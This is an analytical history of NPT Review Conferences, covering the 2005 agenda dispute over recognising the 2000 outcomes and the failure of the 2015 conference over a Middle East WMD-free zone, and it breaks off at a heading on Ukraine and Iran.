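The 2005 conference should have been the first to measure governments against the thirteen steps, but members spent most of it arguing over whether to use the steps as a measure. They argued first about the opening words of one agenda item and then about the titles of subcommittees. Once they had settled both, the committees had five working days left to discuss the treaty itself.

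### The session that left no agenda

The last preparatory session met in New York from 26 April to 7 May 2004, with Sudjadnan Parnohadiningrat of Indonesia in the chair. According to Simpson and Nielsen (2004), in *Fiddling While Rome Burns?*, members agreed on dates, rules of procedure, officers and finances, which were the minimum for a conference to take place. They could not agree on an agenda, subsidiary bodies or any recommendations, or even on ordering the background papers from the UN Secretariat and the IAEA that every earlier conference had received. On the last evening they bargained for two hours without interpreters and stopped at about eight o'clock.

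Disagreement over item 16, the review of how the treaty was operating, held up the agenda. In 2000 the wording of this item had included the phrase "taking into account the decisions and the resolution" of 1995. Kurosawa (2006), in *The 2005 NPT Review Conference and Nuclear Disarmament*, points out that the obvious wording for 2005 would have kept that phrase and added the final document of 2000. Nearly all members wanted something like this, but the United States, supported by France, did not want the outcome of 2000 to be a basis for the review.

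The two governments found little support for leaving out the 2000 conference altogether. According to Johnson, delegates therefore spent most of the last day on formulas that would play it down by grouping its results with those of earlier conferences. Sudjadnan proposed listing by date every conference that had reached an agreed outcome: 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2000. The United States refused that as well.

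The American position hardened over two years. According to a United Nations record, the Preparatory Committee's first session, in 2002, adopted an agenda for the committee's own meetings that referred to "the outcome of the 2000 Review Conference". The Americans told the same session that they no longer supported some of the disarmament conclusions of 2000, and gave the ABM Treaty and the CTBT as examples. In 2003 they said they no longer supported all thirteen steps but still supported Article VI. In 2004 John Bolton, the under-secretary of state for arms control, told members not to divert attention from treaty violations "by focusing on Article VI issues that do not exist".

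Not every government saw the missing agenda as a serious problem. Five days after the session closed, a British minister told Parliament that members had agreed "the key procedural issues" and that this met the United Kingdom's main objective (Hansard, 2004).

### Item 16

Sergio Duarte of Brazil, the president-designate, spent the following year travelling between capitals to find a wording. Shortly before the conference, the United States accepted the list of dates it had turned down in 2004, but Egypt now rejected it. Johnson (2005), in *Politics and Protection*, explains that Egypt wanted the agenda to concentrate on 1995 and 2000, the years of the Middle East resolution and the thirteen steps. A list of four dates would have given those commitments the same standing as declarations that were twenty and thirty years old.

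The refusal left Egypt worse off. The list would at least have named the 2000 conference, which the later drafts did not. It also damaged Egypt's relations with Sweden, a fellow member of the New Agenda Coalition, whose ambassador was about to chair one of the main committees.

The conference opened on Monday 2 May without an agenda. That morning Duarte settled how to handle North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. Members disagreed about whether it had legally left, so Duarte had the secretariat keep the country's nameplate in the room, as the chairs of the preparatory sessions had done. Every government could accept this because none had to say whether North Korea was still a member.

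He tried a similar approach with item 16. On Friday 6 May he proposed an agenda that said only "Review of the operation of the Treaty" and mentioned no earlier conference. It would come with a one-sentence statement from the president that members would conduct the review "in the light of the decisions and the resolution of previous Conferences" and could discuss any issue a member raised.

Egypt objected and asked for two changes, according to Arms Control Today's *Divisions Foil NPT Review Conference*. It wanted to replace "in the light of" with "taking into account", the phrase in the 2000 agenda, because a different phrase could suggest that the earlier commitments now counted for less. It also wanted to add "outcomes" to "decisions" and "resolution", so that the wording would cover the final document adopted in 2000. "Decisions" and "resolution" were the formal names of the 1995 texts,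 and a government could later say that the 2000 document was neither.

According to an editors' note to du Preez's interview with Duarte, *Keeping the NPT Together*, the United States also wanted the agenda to mention "recent developments" alongside the outcomes of 1995 and 2000, presumably with Iran's nuclear programme in mind. In other accounts, the United States opposed any mention of 2000. Both could be true if the Americans preferred to leave 2000 out and would have accepted it only in exchange for the mention of "recent developments", but no source confirms that they offered such a trade.

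Duarte suspended the meeting and resumed private consultations. On Wednesday 11 May Egypt withdrew its amendment, and the conference adopted the agenda as Duarte had drafted it. An asterisk beside item 16 referred readers to his statement. Malaysia then said on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement that the basis of the review included the 1995 conference and the decision in 2000 "to adopt by consensus its Final Document".

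The two sides adopted the same agenda but interpreted it differently. The non-aligned states believed that the asterisk covered both statements and so put the year 2000 on the record. The United States could rely on the text of the agenda, which did not mention 2000.

The disagreement came back in the last week. By then the drafting committee was writing only a record of the proceedings, and the secretariat had printed the two statements in neighbouring paragraphs. John Freeman, the British ambassador, objected that the asterisk referred only to the president's statement. The United Kingdom, which coordinates the Western group at NPT meetings, had reportedly described the deal to the group that way. Several Western delegations said informally that they were content with the secretariat's version, but Freeman maintained his objection. The final record prints the president's statement in full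 but only mentions the non-aligned statement and gives its document number.

### Security assurances and subcommittees

The agenda alone did not allow the committees to start work, because members still had to decide which subsidiary bodies to set up. A subject with its own subsidiary body gets a chair, a share of the meeting time and usually a draft text, so governments fight over which subjects get one. Simpson and Nielsen note that two of the three subjects given special time in the preparatory sessions received such a body in 2000. For that reason, delegations had quarrelled even over the timetable in 2004.

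The main dispute concerned security assurances. All five nuclear-weapon states had given them in 1995, but only China's were unconditional and none were treaty commitments. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted a binding agreement, and in 2000 NPT members had asked the Preparatory Committee to make recommendations. The United States thought this was the wrong priority, and argued in 2004 that extending the pledges mattered less and less beside "the very real threat from NPT violators and non-state actors".

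The non-aligned states asked for one subsidiary body on disarmament and another on security assurances. Duarte persuaded them to accept a single body for both. The United States then opposed any mention of security assurances in that body's title or mandate, which annoyed its allies and took up more days. On Wednesday 18 May members agreed on three bodies. One would deal with disarmament and security assurances, one with regional questions including the Middle East, and one with withdrawal from the treaty and other provisions.

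Duarte later described the result as one of the conference's few advances, because security assurances had never before been a formal part of the first main committee's work. It had no practical effect in 2005. The chair of the new body wrote seven paragraphs on the subject, and the United States told him it could not accept the draft in any way.

### Five days for substance

The conference had twenty working days. Members adopted the agenda on the eighth day and agreed on the subsidiary bodies on the thirteenth. The committees met for five working days, from 19 to 25 May, and the last two days were for the closing plenary. Kurosawa reports that the committees should have started on 5 May, so they lost ten of their fifteen days.

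Members used some of that time for opening speeches, which more than ninety states gave in the first week and a half, but the speeches did not produce any text. The committees first met on the eighteenth day, counting weekends, and by the same day of the 2000 conference negotiators already had a draft on disarmament.

Each main committee had six formal sessions and gave two to its subsidiary body, though informal meetings added some hours. The committees had to cover disarmament, access to nuclear fuel technology, tougher inspections, terrorism and the first announced withdrawal in the treaty's history. None reached consensus on a substantive report.

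The first main committee, which dealt with disarmament, got furthest. Its members could not agree on its chairs' two papers, but they let the chairs attach them to the committee's report with a note that the papers did not "reflect fully the views of all States parties". The drafts appear in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Politics and Protection* (2005). One called for an assessment of compliance that took account of "the outcomes of the Review Conferences", and so included "outcomes", the word Egypt had wanted. The other would have committed members to report every year on Article VI, whereas the reporting step of 2000 had set no interval.

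The United States marked almost all of the disarmament draft for deletion, including the phrase "systematic and progressive efforts" from 1995 and the unequivocal undertaking of 2000 to eliminate nuclear arsenals. So many passages were in square brackets, which usually mark text that delegations have not agreed on, that Duarte did not send the report to the drafting committee.

**Safeguards and the Middle East.** The chair of the second main committee had written a bland paper on safeguards to avoid quarrels. Iran and Egypt blocked a separate paper from the committee's subsidiary body on regional questions. One long paragraph in that paper described the IAEA's findings on Iran and called on its government to suspend uranium enrichment. Iran wanted the whole paragraph removed and would not let the paper go forward even with the paragraph in brackets. Another paragraph asked members to put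 new pressure on Israel to join the treaty, partly by denying it nuclear technology. The United States and some other Western states opposed this. On 24 May the committee decided to report only on procedure.

A paragraph on North Korea disappeared in the same way. China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States had been drafting it together, and Johnson thinks they would have agreed on it if agreement on the rest of the paper had been possible.

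**Nuclear energy and withdrawal.** The third main committee came close to sending its report forward with brackets. Late in the week, Egypt submitted a paper on bringing the remaining states into the treaty. When the committee did not take it up, Egypt refused to let the chair attach the text on withdrawal, reportedly because delegations had not properly discussed a revised version. The chair, Elisabet Borsiin-Bonnier of Sweden, dropped that text to save the rest of the report. Just before she brought down the gavel, the United States objected to the report because it lacked the withdrawal text.

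The later stages of the conference make it hard to blame the agenda for everything. Iran would have opposed a paragraph about itself however long the committee had, and several diplomats told Arms Control Today (*Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Meeting Sputters*) that more time would not have changed the result. They may be right about a complete final document, but the ten missing days might at least have allowed some partial agreement on nuclear energy or withdrawal. The third committee had agreed on much of its text after only five days, and in 1990 and 1995 the second and third committees reached consensus even though the first did not.

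The groups that had brokered the 2000 deal were also divided. The five nuclear-weapon states worked on a joint statement until the final days but gave up because the United States would not endorse the CTBT. The seven members of the New Agenda Coalition could not produce a closing statement, and according to Johnson the Egyptians and the Swedes were barely speaking to each other. The European Union arrived with a 43-paragraph common position but no plan for getting it adopted, and the United Kingdom sometimes broke with the other members to side with the United States.

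### Why an empty document suited so many

The United States argued that the world had changed since 2000. North Korea had left the treaty and said it had nuclear weapons, inspectors had discovered that Iran had hidden nuclear work for eighteen years, and the attacks of September 2001 had made terrorism Washington's main concern. Stephen Rademaker, the assistant secretary of state who gave the opening American speech, called non-compliance the most serious challenge in the treaty's history. His colleague Jackie Sanders added the legal argument that nothing a review conference adopts can replace, reinterpret or add to the treaty's own obligations.

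Her argument is legally defensible, but states can be reviewed against a commitment that isn't binding, and the United States had joined the consensus on this one only five years earlier. By 2005 it had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty and announced that it would never join the CTBT, so an honest review against the thirteen steps would have been unfavorable to it.

The non-aligned states had their own reason to hold out, which Simpson and Nielsen had explained a year earlier. These states had expected each review after 1995 to build on the last. If the nuclear-weapon states could drop the commitments of 2000 when these became inconvenient, nobody had reason to trust any new ones. Keeping the old text intact therefore mattered more to them than agreeing a new one, even if that meant no progress on non-proliferation. Some Western governments sympathised. One European official told Arms Control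 Today that countries that no longer accepted the whole of the 2000 document "undermine the value of any [NPT] final document".

By the last week, important non-aligned delegations were saying openly that they would prefer no agreement to one that ignored or diluted the disarmament commitments. The American deletions suggest that they had judged correctly what was on offer. Any disarmament text the United States would have accepted in May 2005 would have been weaker than the one agreed in 2000 and, as the more recent consensus, might have replaced it. On the closing day, Johnson (2005) wrote in *Spineless NPT Conference Papers Over Cracks and Ends with a Whimper* that the agreements of 1995 and 2000 still stood as benchmarks.

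This turned out to be partly right, because the members built on the thirteen steps again in 2010. But the strategy preserved the steps as a standard for review by not applying them in 2005, so nobody formally assessed what governments had done since 2000. It also worked only because a new American administration took a different view, which Egypt could not have known in 2005.

Egypt and the United States blamed each other. Rademaker told a congressional subcommittee in June that "Egypt was second to none in creating obstacles". Maged Abdelaziz, Egypt's ambassador to the United Nations, replied that countries that ignored past agreements were responsible, and that Egypt had defended the "balance of commitments" between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. Johnson sides mostly with Egypt. She thinks the United States and Iran were protecting their own nuclear options, while Egypt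 was trying, sometimes ineptly, to protect the treaty.

Her distinction is fair for the agenda, where Egypt was asking members to respect what they had all accepted. It is harder to apply to the third committee, because the text on withdrawal did not weaken the commitments of 2000, and Egypt blocked it after failing to get its own paper considered.

Iran had the least reason to regret the outcome, because the conference put no criticism of its enrichment programme on record. The United States had wanted such criticism more than any other country, and had also proposed stricter non-proliferation rules. Daryl Kimball, of the Arms Control Association in Washington, concluded that the American strategy had ruined whatever chance those proposals had.

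### Duarte and his critic

Johnson criticises the president most sharply for how he handled Egypt's proposed amendment on 6 May. She argues that he should have put it before the conference and required any objectors, which would have meant the United States, to explain their objections in public. Instead he suspended the meeting, which let the Americans stay in the background while Egypt, which had spoken up, took the blame for the delay.

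She also thinks he gave up too early. She says he never called negotiations on separate decisions or resolutions like those of 1995. He reportedly wanted to close the conference a day early and had to be talked out of it. She asks whether Brazil hoped to please the great powers because it wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council, or wanted to protect its own enrichment programme, but she has no evidence for either.

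Duarte answered his critics in the interview with du Preez. He said that a president cannot manufacture or impose solutions, and can do little when governments "prefer to prevent substantive discussion through procedural wrangling". He had avoided confrontations in which a large majority pressed its view on one or a few states, because he thought they would divide the membership further, and he still believed he had been right.

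He also considered adjourning and meeting again later, but never formally proposed it because members would have had to agree on a date, a venue and funding, and he saw no support for it. Once the committees had failed, he and the secretariat tried to write a short declaration that members could adopt without discussion, but the first reactions showed that this was "an impossible dream". He decided against a statement in his own name because it would have bound nobody else, and earlier statements of that kind had soon been forgotten. He wanted the members to face their failure and did not want to help them disguise it.

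This answers part of the criticism. Duarte did look for a smaller result, though only in private and at the end. His reply about 6 May is weaker. A president can ask a government to explain its objection without outvoting it, and Abdallah Baali had got results in 2000 by threatening to ask.

Still, Baali was dealing with governments that feared being blamed for a failure. In 2005 the Americans had told the press beforehand that an agreed document did not matter to them, and their objections to the thirteen steps were well known. A public challenge might have settled the agenda that Friday instead of the following Wednesday, but it probably would not have persuaded the United States to accept a review based on the 2000 document.

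Duarte drew one practical lesson, that an agenda should be as short and neutral as possible and leave room for every question. His own draft met that description, but it failed because it omitted any mention of the 2000 conference. One side had spent a year seeking that omission, so it was not neutral.

The members solved the problem with more explicit wording. At the 2009 preparatory session the chair, Boniface Chidyausiku of Zimbabwe, took the 2000 agenda, which referred to the decisions and resolution of 1995, and added the words "and the Final Document of the 2000 Review Conference". Johnson (2009), in *Laying Substantive Groundwork for 2010*, recounts that France tried to insert a reference to developments since 2000, got no American or British support, and gave way. The members adopted the agenda on the third day. Most of them had wanted essentially the same wording in 2004, and the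 main change since then was that the Obama administration was willing to accept it.

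## Handling a dispute about a state outside the treaty: the Middle East zone and the 2015 conference

Arab states accepted the 2010 action plan only because the members also committed themselves to a conference by 2012 on a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to The World (2013). The zone conference never took place, and the 2015 review failed because members disagreed over how to convene a new one.

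The zone would mean little without Israel, which has never joined the NPT. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but most governments assume that it has the only ones in the region. After the 2010 review, its government said that, as a non-signatory, it was not obligated by the members' decisions. Egypt and the other Arab states were therefore bargaining with governments that could promise to call a conference on the zone but not that Israel would attend. Israel has no say in a review conference and attended the one in 2015 only as an observer, but the United States protected its interests there by refusing terms that Israel rejected.

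### From the 1995 resolution to the missed conference of 2012

The Middle East resolution of 1995 was part of the deal that made the treaty permanent. The Arab states had kept their side by letting the extension go through and could not take it back, so they regarded the zone as something they were owed. The resolution set no date and named nobody to organise the negotiations. In 2010 the NPT Review Conference restated that the resolution "remains valid until the goals and objectives are achieved".

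That year the members also gave the UN Secretary-General and the three sponsors of the resolution (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) the task of organising a conference by the end of 2012, "to be attended by all States of the Middle East". Meier points out that Washington accepted this compromise with Egypt despite Israel's opposition. The Americans relied on the mandate's phrase "on the basis of arrangements freely arrived at" by the states of the region, which they took to mean that Israel had to agree to the terms before the conference could meet. Egypt saw the mandate as a commitment by three powerful governments to meet a deadline. The mandate did not specify what would happen if Israel refused.

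Preparations for the conference on the zone began slowly. Kane (2023), who became the UN's disarmament chief a few months after the search for a facilitator ended, writes in *The Consultations in Glion and Geneva* that one party or another rejected the first two or three names. The organisers appointed Jaakko Laajava, a senior Finnish diplomat, on 14 October 2011, more than sixteen months after the review conference, and Finland agreed to host the conference on the zone.

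In November 2012 the organisers postponed the conference. Egypt's ambassador Hisham Badr said every country in the region but one had committed to attend, and condemned the "unilateral postponement", according to Defense One's *U.S. Envoy Questions Middle East Verve for WMD-Free Zone* (2013). The Arab States (2015) complained that nobody had consulted them first. In April 2013 Egypt walked out of a preparatory session for the next review in protest.

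Governments explained the postponement differently. Thomas Countryman, then the American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, attributes it to a lack of consensus about the agenda (Countryman (2020), in *Learning From the 2015 NPT Review Conference*). A Russian account in *Russia in Global Affairs* holds that Israel avoided discussing its participation and that the United States let the conference fail because it did not want to annoy an ally. These explanations are compatible, because Israel would not commit itself without an agenda it could accept, and under the American reading of the mandate, that was a good enough reason to wait.

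### Five rounds of talks in Switzerland

As a fallback, the organisers had discussed holding informal talks to get every country in the region involved when they met in Helsinki on 31 May 2012, according to Ulyanov (2023), a Russian diplomat who took part in the process. The first session took place in Glion, Switzerland, in October 2013. Four more followed by June 2014, some of them in Geneva. Israeli and Arab diplomats had not discussed the subject face to face since the 1990s.

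Israel and the Arab states were trying to agree on an agenda for the postponed conference. Israel wanted it to cover regional security as a whole, including conventional weapons, while the Arab states wanted to limit it to weapons of mass destruction, the subject of the 1995 resolution. Academic Peace Orchestra Middle East (2017), a network of researchers on the region, labels these positions "Peace First" and "Disarmament First" and considers the gap between them the main reason the two sides agreed no joint agenda. The agenda mattered because it would show whether Israel had to discuss its weapons before its neighbours had dealt with its security concerns.

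Countryman recalls some flexibility on all sides, but the talks lapsed. According to UNIDIR, the Arab League's committee of senior officials would attend a proposed drafting session only if it was held under UN auspices and in line with the 1995 resolution and the 2010 mandate. Laajava then suggested a sixth meeting in April 2015, or after the review conference if the Arab states preferred, and assured them that Israel was willing to attend. The committee replied that, with the review conference so close, it would raise the matter there.

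Issacharoff (2023), an Israeli negotiator, stresses in *The Consultations in Glion and Geneva* that the talks ended even though Israel was willing to continue. The Arab states also had a reason to wait for the review conference. The informal talks fell outside the 2010 mandate, so they could continue for years without bringing the promised conference any closer. But waiting moved the subject from talks in which Israel was negotiating to a meeting it could only observe. The Arab states gained some leverage over the United States, which wanted a final document, but lost direct contact with Israel, whose agreement they needed.

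### How the draft took shape

Egypt wrote a new plan, which the Arab Group submitted on 22 April 2015, five days before the review opened. Under the plan, the Secretary-General alone would convene the conference within 180 days of the review's final document, and nobody could postpone it. The conference would then meet every year. One working group would handle the zone's scope, borders and prohibitions, and another would handle verification. Rauf notes in *The 2015 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* that the plan left out the three sponsors, whom some Arab governments blamed for the failure of 2012. According to TradeArabia's *Mideast nuke arms ban talks fail over row*, the conference would go ahead with or without Israel, with no agreed agenda and no discussion of regional security.

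The United States took the opposite position. In its opening statement, it said it was still committed to a conference if all the states of the region agreed to the terms, but saw no prospect of progress "absent the consent of the states involved" (UNIDIR).

Two attempts at a compromise ran in parallel. Russia worked mainly with Egypt and published its text on 14 May as *Conference on the establishment of a Middle East zone* (Russian Federation, 2015). The Spanish diplomat who chaired the subsidiary body on regional questions was drafting another text, which was the normal procedure. His 20 May version appears in Rauf's daily reports for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (Rauf (2015), in *2015 Review Conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*).

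The president, Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, used the Russian paper as the basis for her draft, according to UNIDIR's *Russia introduces a working paper at the 2015 NPT RevCon*. The wording bears this out. Her text, which the NPT Review Conference (2015) later issued as a working paper, set out this sequence:

1. By 1 July 2015 the Secretary-General would appoint a special representative to prepare the conference, with the support of the three sponsors.
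2. The states of the region (the members of the Arab League, Iran and Israel) would begin direct consultations "without delay". All of them would receive invitations to the preparatory meetings, whose purpose was to reach consensus on an agenda.
3. Once they had agreed on an agenda, the Secretary-General would convene the conference within 45 days.
4. The conference would meet no later than 1 March 2016. The Secretary-General, the sponsors and all other NPT members would ensure that nobody postponed it.
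5. The states of the region would take all substantive decisions by consensus, both in the preparations and at the conference. The five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA and several other organisations would attend as observers.
6. The conference would aim to start a continuous process of negotiating a binding treaty on the zone, and would decide on the next steps.

If the states of the region had used the full 45 days, they would have needed an agenda by the middle of January 2016. The table compares the draft with the 2010 mandate and the two papers that came before it.

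| Text | Latest date | Attendance | If there is no agreed agenda | "Arrangements freely arrived at" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate of 2010 | End of 2012 | "To be attended by all" states of the region | Not covered | Applies to the conference, on the American reading |
| Russian paper, 14 May 2015 | 1 March 2016 | All invited | Invitations go out anyway after 15 January | Absent |
| Subsidiary body chair's paper, 20 May 2015 | 15 December 2015 | "To be attended by all" | Invitations go out anyway after 15 November | Same position as in 2010 |
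| President's draft, 22 May 2015 | 1 March 2016 | All "will be invited" | Not covered | Applies to the treaty on the zone |

Two changes of wording weakened Israel's position compared with 2010. Feroukhi's draft said that all states "will be invited" to the conference instead of that they were "to attend", so the conference could properly take place even if one of them stayed away. The draft kept the phrase about arrangements freely arrived at, which accounts of the dispute often describe as missing, but used it to describe the future treaty. Israel would still have been free to reject a treaty, but it could not have prevented the conference that was supposed to negotiate one.

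### Whether the conference could have met without an agenda

Rose Gottemoeller, the under-secretary of state who led the American delegation, told the closing meeting that the draft contained "unrealistic and unworkable conditions" and an "arbitrary deadline". According to UNIDIR's *US Concluding Remarks at the 2015 NPT RevCon*, she said a Middle East zone should emerge from the region, with the full mutual consent of all its states. She evidently read the draft as requiring a conference by 1 March whether or not Israel had accepted the agenda.

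Rauf disputed the objectors' claims in an essay for SIPRI (2015). He wrote that the draft called on all the states of the region, including Israel, to reach a consensus on the agenda, and that a conference could in any case open without an agreed agenda. The NPT's own preparatory session had done so in 2007 and had negotiated its agenda after convening.

The draft does not settle the question. It contains a final date and a rule for what happens once the states agree on an agenda, but no rule for what happens if they fail to agree. Feroukhi left out the Russian sentence that told the Secretary-General to send invitations regardless, which supports Rauf's view. But the final date has no exceptions, and another clause rules out postponement. The James Martin Center's *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* (2015), published within days, likewise notes that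 the draft seemed to suggest that the conference would take place even without agreement.

Rauf's example of the 2007 session also weakens his case, because it is a precedent for meeting without an agenda, which is what the Americans were objecting to. Gottemoeller was probably right on the narrow question of what the text required.

It is harder to say how much this would have harmed Israel. Israel could have attended and used the consensus rule to block any substantive decision, or it could have stayed away. However, the draft did not specify whether the other states could reach consensus if Israel was absent. If they could, Israel would have had to choose between attending on terms it had not accepted and letting its neighbours write a treaty text without it.

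Egypt thought this kind of pressure was necessary. An Egyptian official told Davenport that "without deadlines, no progress will be made" and that Israel would keep refusing to compromise on the agenda (Davenport (2015), in *Mideast Zone Plan Stymies NPT Meeting*). The failure to hold the conference in 2012 as planned supported this view. Under the American reading of "freely arrived at", one government could delay the conference indefinitely by withholding its agreement. But a deadline could only produce a meeting, and NPT members had no way to make Israel negotiate there.

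### The last 24 hours

Countryman has published the most detailed account of how the conference ended, but the White House had sent him to Jerusalem for the last week, so he was not in New York. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had reacted angrily to the 2010 compromise, although American diplomats had kept his officials informed, and the White House wanted to ensure he could not claim to be surprised again. Countryman therefore knew his government's instructions at first hand but must have learned from colleagues what happened in the negotiating room.

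By his account, the Americans had expected to compromise. Egypt's delegation met the Israeli observers on the second day but showed no interest in wording that Israel and the United States could accept. Several heads of Arab delegations objected privately to Egypt's hard line, and the Egyptians took the matter directly to those delegates' foreign ministries. Egypt largely ignored the Spanish chair and put off discussing the zone until most of the other subjects were close to settled.

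At three in the afternoon on Thursday 21 May, Feroukhi told the delegations they would have a draft by ten that night. Rauf reported that many were still waiting in the UN building at midnight. Feroukhi was negotiating the Middle East passage with Egypt, the United States and Russia, and had largely left out the United Kingdom, though it had sponsored the 1995 resolution. Countryman says that the Americans and Egyptians settled several secondary points and that the Americans were willing to let the Secretary-General start the process. The two sides could not agree on the March deadline or on Egypt's demand to remove "freely arrived at" from the mandate for the conference.

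Feroukhi paused the talks shortly before one in the morning and asked everyone to be ready to resume. About an hour later she issued a final draft. According to Countryman, it left out the small compromises reached that evening and went back to the original Egyptian text.

On Friday morning Feroukhi tried to rescue the draft by looking for other wording and asking whether the United States could put its concerns on record without blocking the document. The White House told its delegation to hold firm on both points, even if that meant blocking a text it otherwise accepted. The Americans told her this and advised her simply to announce that there was no agreement, as President Viet would do in 2026. She decided to present the draft in the plenary anyway.

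The Americans had heard that some non-aligned governments disliked the weak passages on disarmament, so they briefly considered keeping quiet in case another delegation objected first. The plenary was due at three but began at about a quarter past six. Feroukhi skipped the general debate and went straight to the draft, which left the Americans no time to wait. Tunisia said that the Arab Group would accept the draft despite its flaws. The United States then declared that there was no agreement, and the United Kingdom and Canada also rejected the passage on the zone. Iran asked for a suspension on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement. The suspension lasted up to an hour and changed nothing, and Feroukhi closed the conference at about a quarter past nine.

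### Testing Countryman's account

Other sources confirm the timetable. Canada's delegate complained in the plenary that the proposal had reached delegations at two in the morning. Wan (2015) writes in *Why the 2015 NPT Review Conference Fell Apart* that the late draft left delegates very little time to consult their governments. The journey to Israel is also consistent with Rauf's report on 20 May that a senior official had gone to Tel Aviv.

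Countryman's statement that Feroukhi went back to the "original Egyptian text" is misleading if he means Egypt's April plan. That plan would have required a conference by mid-November 2015, while her draft allowed until the following March. Her draft also gave the three sponsors a supporting role, set aside time for talks on an agenda and required consensus on substance. Egypt's representative exaggerated when he told the plenary that his country had shown "utmost flexibility", but Egypt had changed its position considerably since April. If Countryman instead means the version that Egypt brought to Thursday's talks, his complaint concerns the compromises of a single evening, and no published text shows what those were.

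He also suggests that the United States could probably have accepted the text that the Spanish chair eventually produced. If he means the paper of 20 May, the suggestion weakens part of the official American case. That paper set a deadline of 15 December 2015, earlier than the one in Feroukhi's draft, so Gottemoeller's complaint about an arbitrary deadline would have applied to it even more strongly. It also stated explicitly that invitations would go out without an agreed agenda, and the Secretary-General and the three sponsors would have guaranteed that the conference would not be postponed. It mainly offered Washington the 2010 language, which required that all states attend and that the arrangements be freely arrived at. The Americans could have cited that language later if Israel refused to come. A text like this might have saved the review conference, but it would probably have led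 to the same argument as in 2012.

Accounts of Russia's role agree on the facts but not on the motive. Egypt told the plenary that it had worked "in partnership with the Russian Federation", and the Russian foreign ministry said the plan rested on its own "ideas and practical proposals" (Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015)). Countryman suspects that Moscow expected to gain either way, by taking credit for a compromise or by letting the United States take the blame for blocking a document whose disarmament passages Russia disliked. The Russian delegate confirmed that his government had reservations about the draft but said it would have joined the consensus. Countryman admits he does not know what Russia told Feroukhi that night.

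He applies similar reasoning to Egypt. If the United States gave in, Egypt would win, and if it did not, Egypt could say that the United States had again protected Israel against the rest of the world. A commentator at the American blog Arms Control Wonk (2015) went further and wrote that Egypt had "acted to ensure failure". Egypt's behaviour does not support that very well, because a government that wanted the conference to fail had no need to give up its 180-day limit or bring the sponsors back in. Egypt more likely wanted the document, provided that Israel could not stop the zone conference from meeting, and either misjudged the American response or did not mind it.

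The United States also had reasons outside the text for refusing. The White House was two months away from a nuclear agreement with Iran, which Israel strongly opposed, and Countryman writes that the agreement mattered far more to the American leadership than the review conference. He was somewhat satisfied to have avoided another quarrel with Netanyahu, but more disappointed at the missed opportunity. Netanyahu thanked Washington for blocking a text that would "single out Israel". The draft did call on Israel by name to join the treaty, but it named India, Pakistan and South Sudan in the same sentence, and in 2000 the United States had accepted a passage naming Israel.

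### Three objectors or four

Records from the day point to three objectors, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, but Countryman writes that the Czech Republic objected too. The United Nations' official press account, *Consensus Eludes Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* (2015), reports objections from those three, and its list of more than thirty-five speakers does not include the Czech Republic. Rauf's report on the closing day for SIPRI does not list a Czech speaker either. Egypt, Iran and Russia each spoke of three objectors, and all had reason to name every country that had blocked the text. Countryman was writing five years later about a session he had not attended. The Czech government may have supported the American position in private, but there is no sign that it did so in the plenary.

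The three objectors differed in their positions. Canada rejected any deadline and said the text tried to "impose" an outcome on all states, including Israel. Britain called the zone the only stumbling block but reaffirmed its commitment to the 1995 resolution and the steps agreed in 2010. The United States announced that the 2010 mandate had expired and all efforts under it were over. Iran, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, found it surprising that two of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official copies, had blocked a document to protect a state that had never signed the treaty.

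Rauf, like the non-aligned states, holds the objectors responsible for the failure. They did block a text that the Arab Group, the Non-Aligned Movement, Russia and China said they could accept. Some of these governments may have said so only because they knew the text would not be adopted, and disputes over disarmament might have caused trouble anyway. But the United States had stated its condition about consent on the first day and repeated it on the last morning, and Egypt, Russia and Feroukhi went ahead with a draft they knew did not meet it. The United States suffered little of the embarrassment that a public objection is supposed to cause, because the Israeli government and its American supporters welcomed the objection.

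### A conference under the General Assembly

After 2015 the Arab states took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2018 the Assembly adopted their proposal by 88 votes to 4, with 75 abstentions. Israel and the United States voted against it. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to convene a one-week conference in 2019 and every year after that until the participants had completed a treaty on the zone.

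The terms closely resemble Feroukhi's draft. The Secretary-General convenes the conference, the 1995 resolution provides the terms of reference, and the states of the region decide by consensus. The terms again use the phrase "arrangements freely arrived at" to describe the treaty. The Assembly could adopt these terms over American opposition because it did not need consensus. Three and a half years after three governments blocked the conference in 2015, the Arab states in effect obtained it without Israel's consent.

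It has met in New York every year since November 2019 except 2020, when the pandemic forced a postponement. Israel and the United States have stayed away. At the first session the participants adopted a political declaration and left open the possibility of Israel joining later. In 2021 they agreed on rules of procedure and set up a working committee to continue discussions between sessions. Later sessions have discussed details of a future treaty, such as definitions and verification, but the sixth, in November 2025, ended without one. The results support both sides of the 2015 argument. As Egypt had said, a fixed date led to a conference, but as the United States had warned, Israel did not attend one held on terms it had not accepted.

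Moving the issue to a separate UN conference seems to have made the review conferences easier. In 2020 Countryman hoped that the new meetings would keep disputes over the zone from wrecking a review. The draft final document of the 2022 review conference acknowledged the UN conference's first two sessions, and neither the Arab states nor the United States blocked it over that passage. The Arab states no longer needed NPT members to convene a conference, so they could settle for recognition of the existing one. The United States could tolerate a sentence that noted the meetings without committing anyone to attend. The document failed because Russia objected to it over Ukraine.

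The evidence from 2026 is weaker because President Viet withheld his draft for a reason other than the zone. By then the United States had a different dispute in the region, with Iran, which is a member of the treaty.

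## Criticising a state that can block the text: Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026

Israel had no vote or veto at the 2015 conference because it had never joined the treaty. Russia and Iran are members, and the consensus rule lets a member block any sentence about itself. A government accused of breaking its obligations has little reason to accept any criticism, and the governments that accused it may refuse a document that ignores the accusation. Iraq accepted a paragraph about itself in 2000, after negotiators had reduced it to a statement of what inspectors could not confirm. In 2022 and 2026 the conference presidents tried other ways of dealing with an accused member, and both conferences failed.

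### A power plant under occupation

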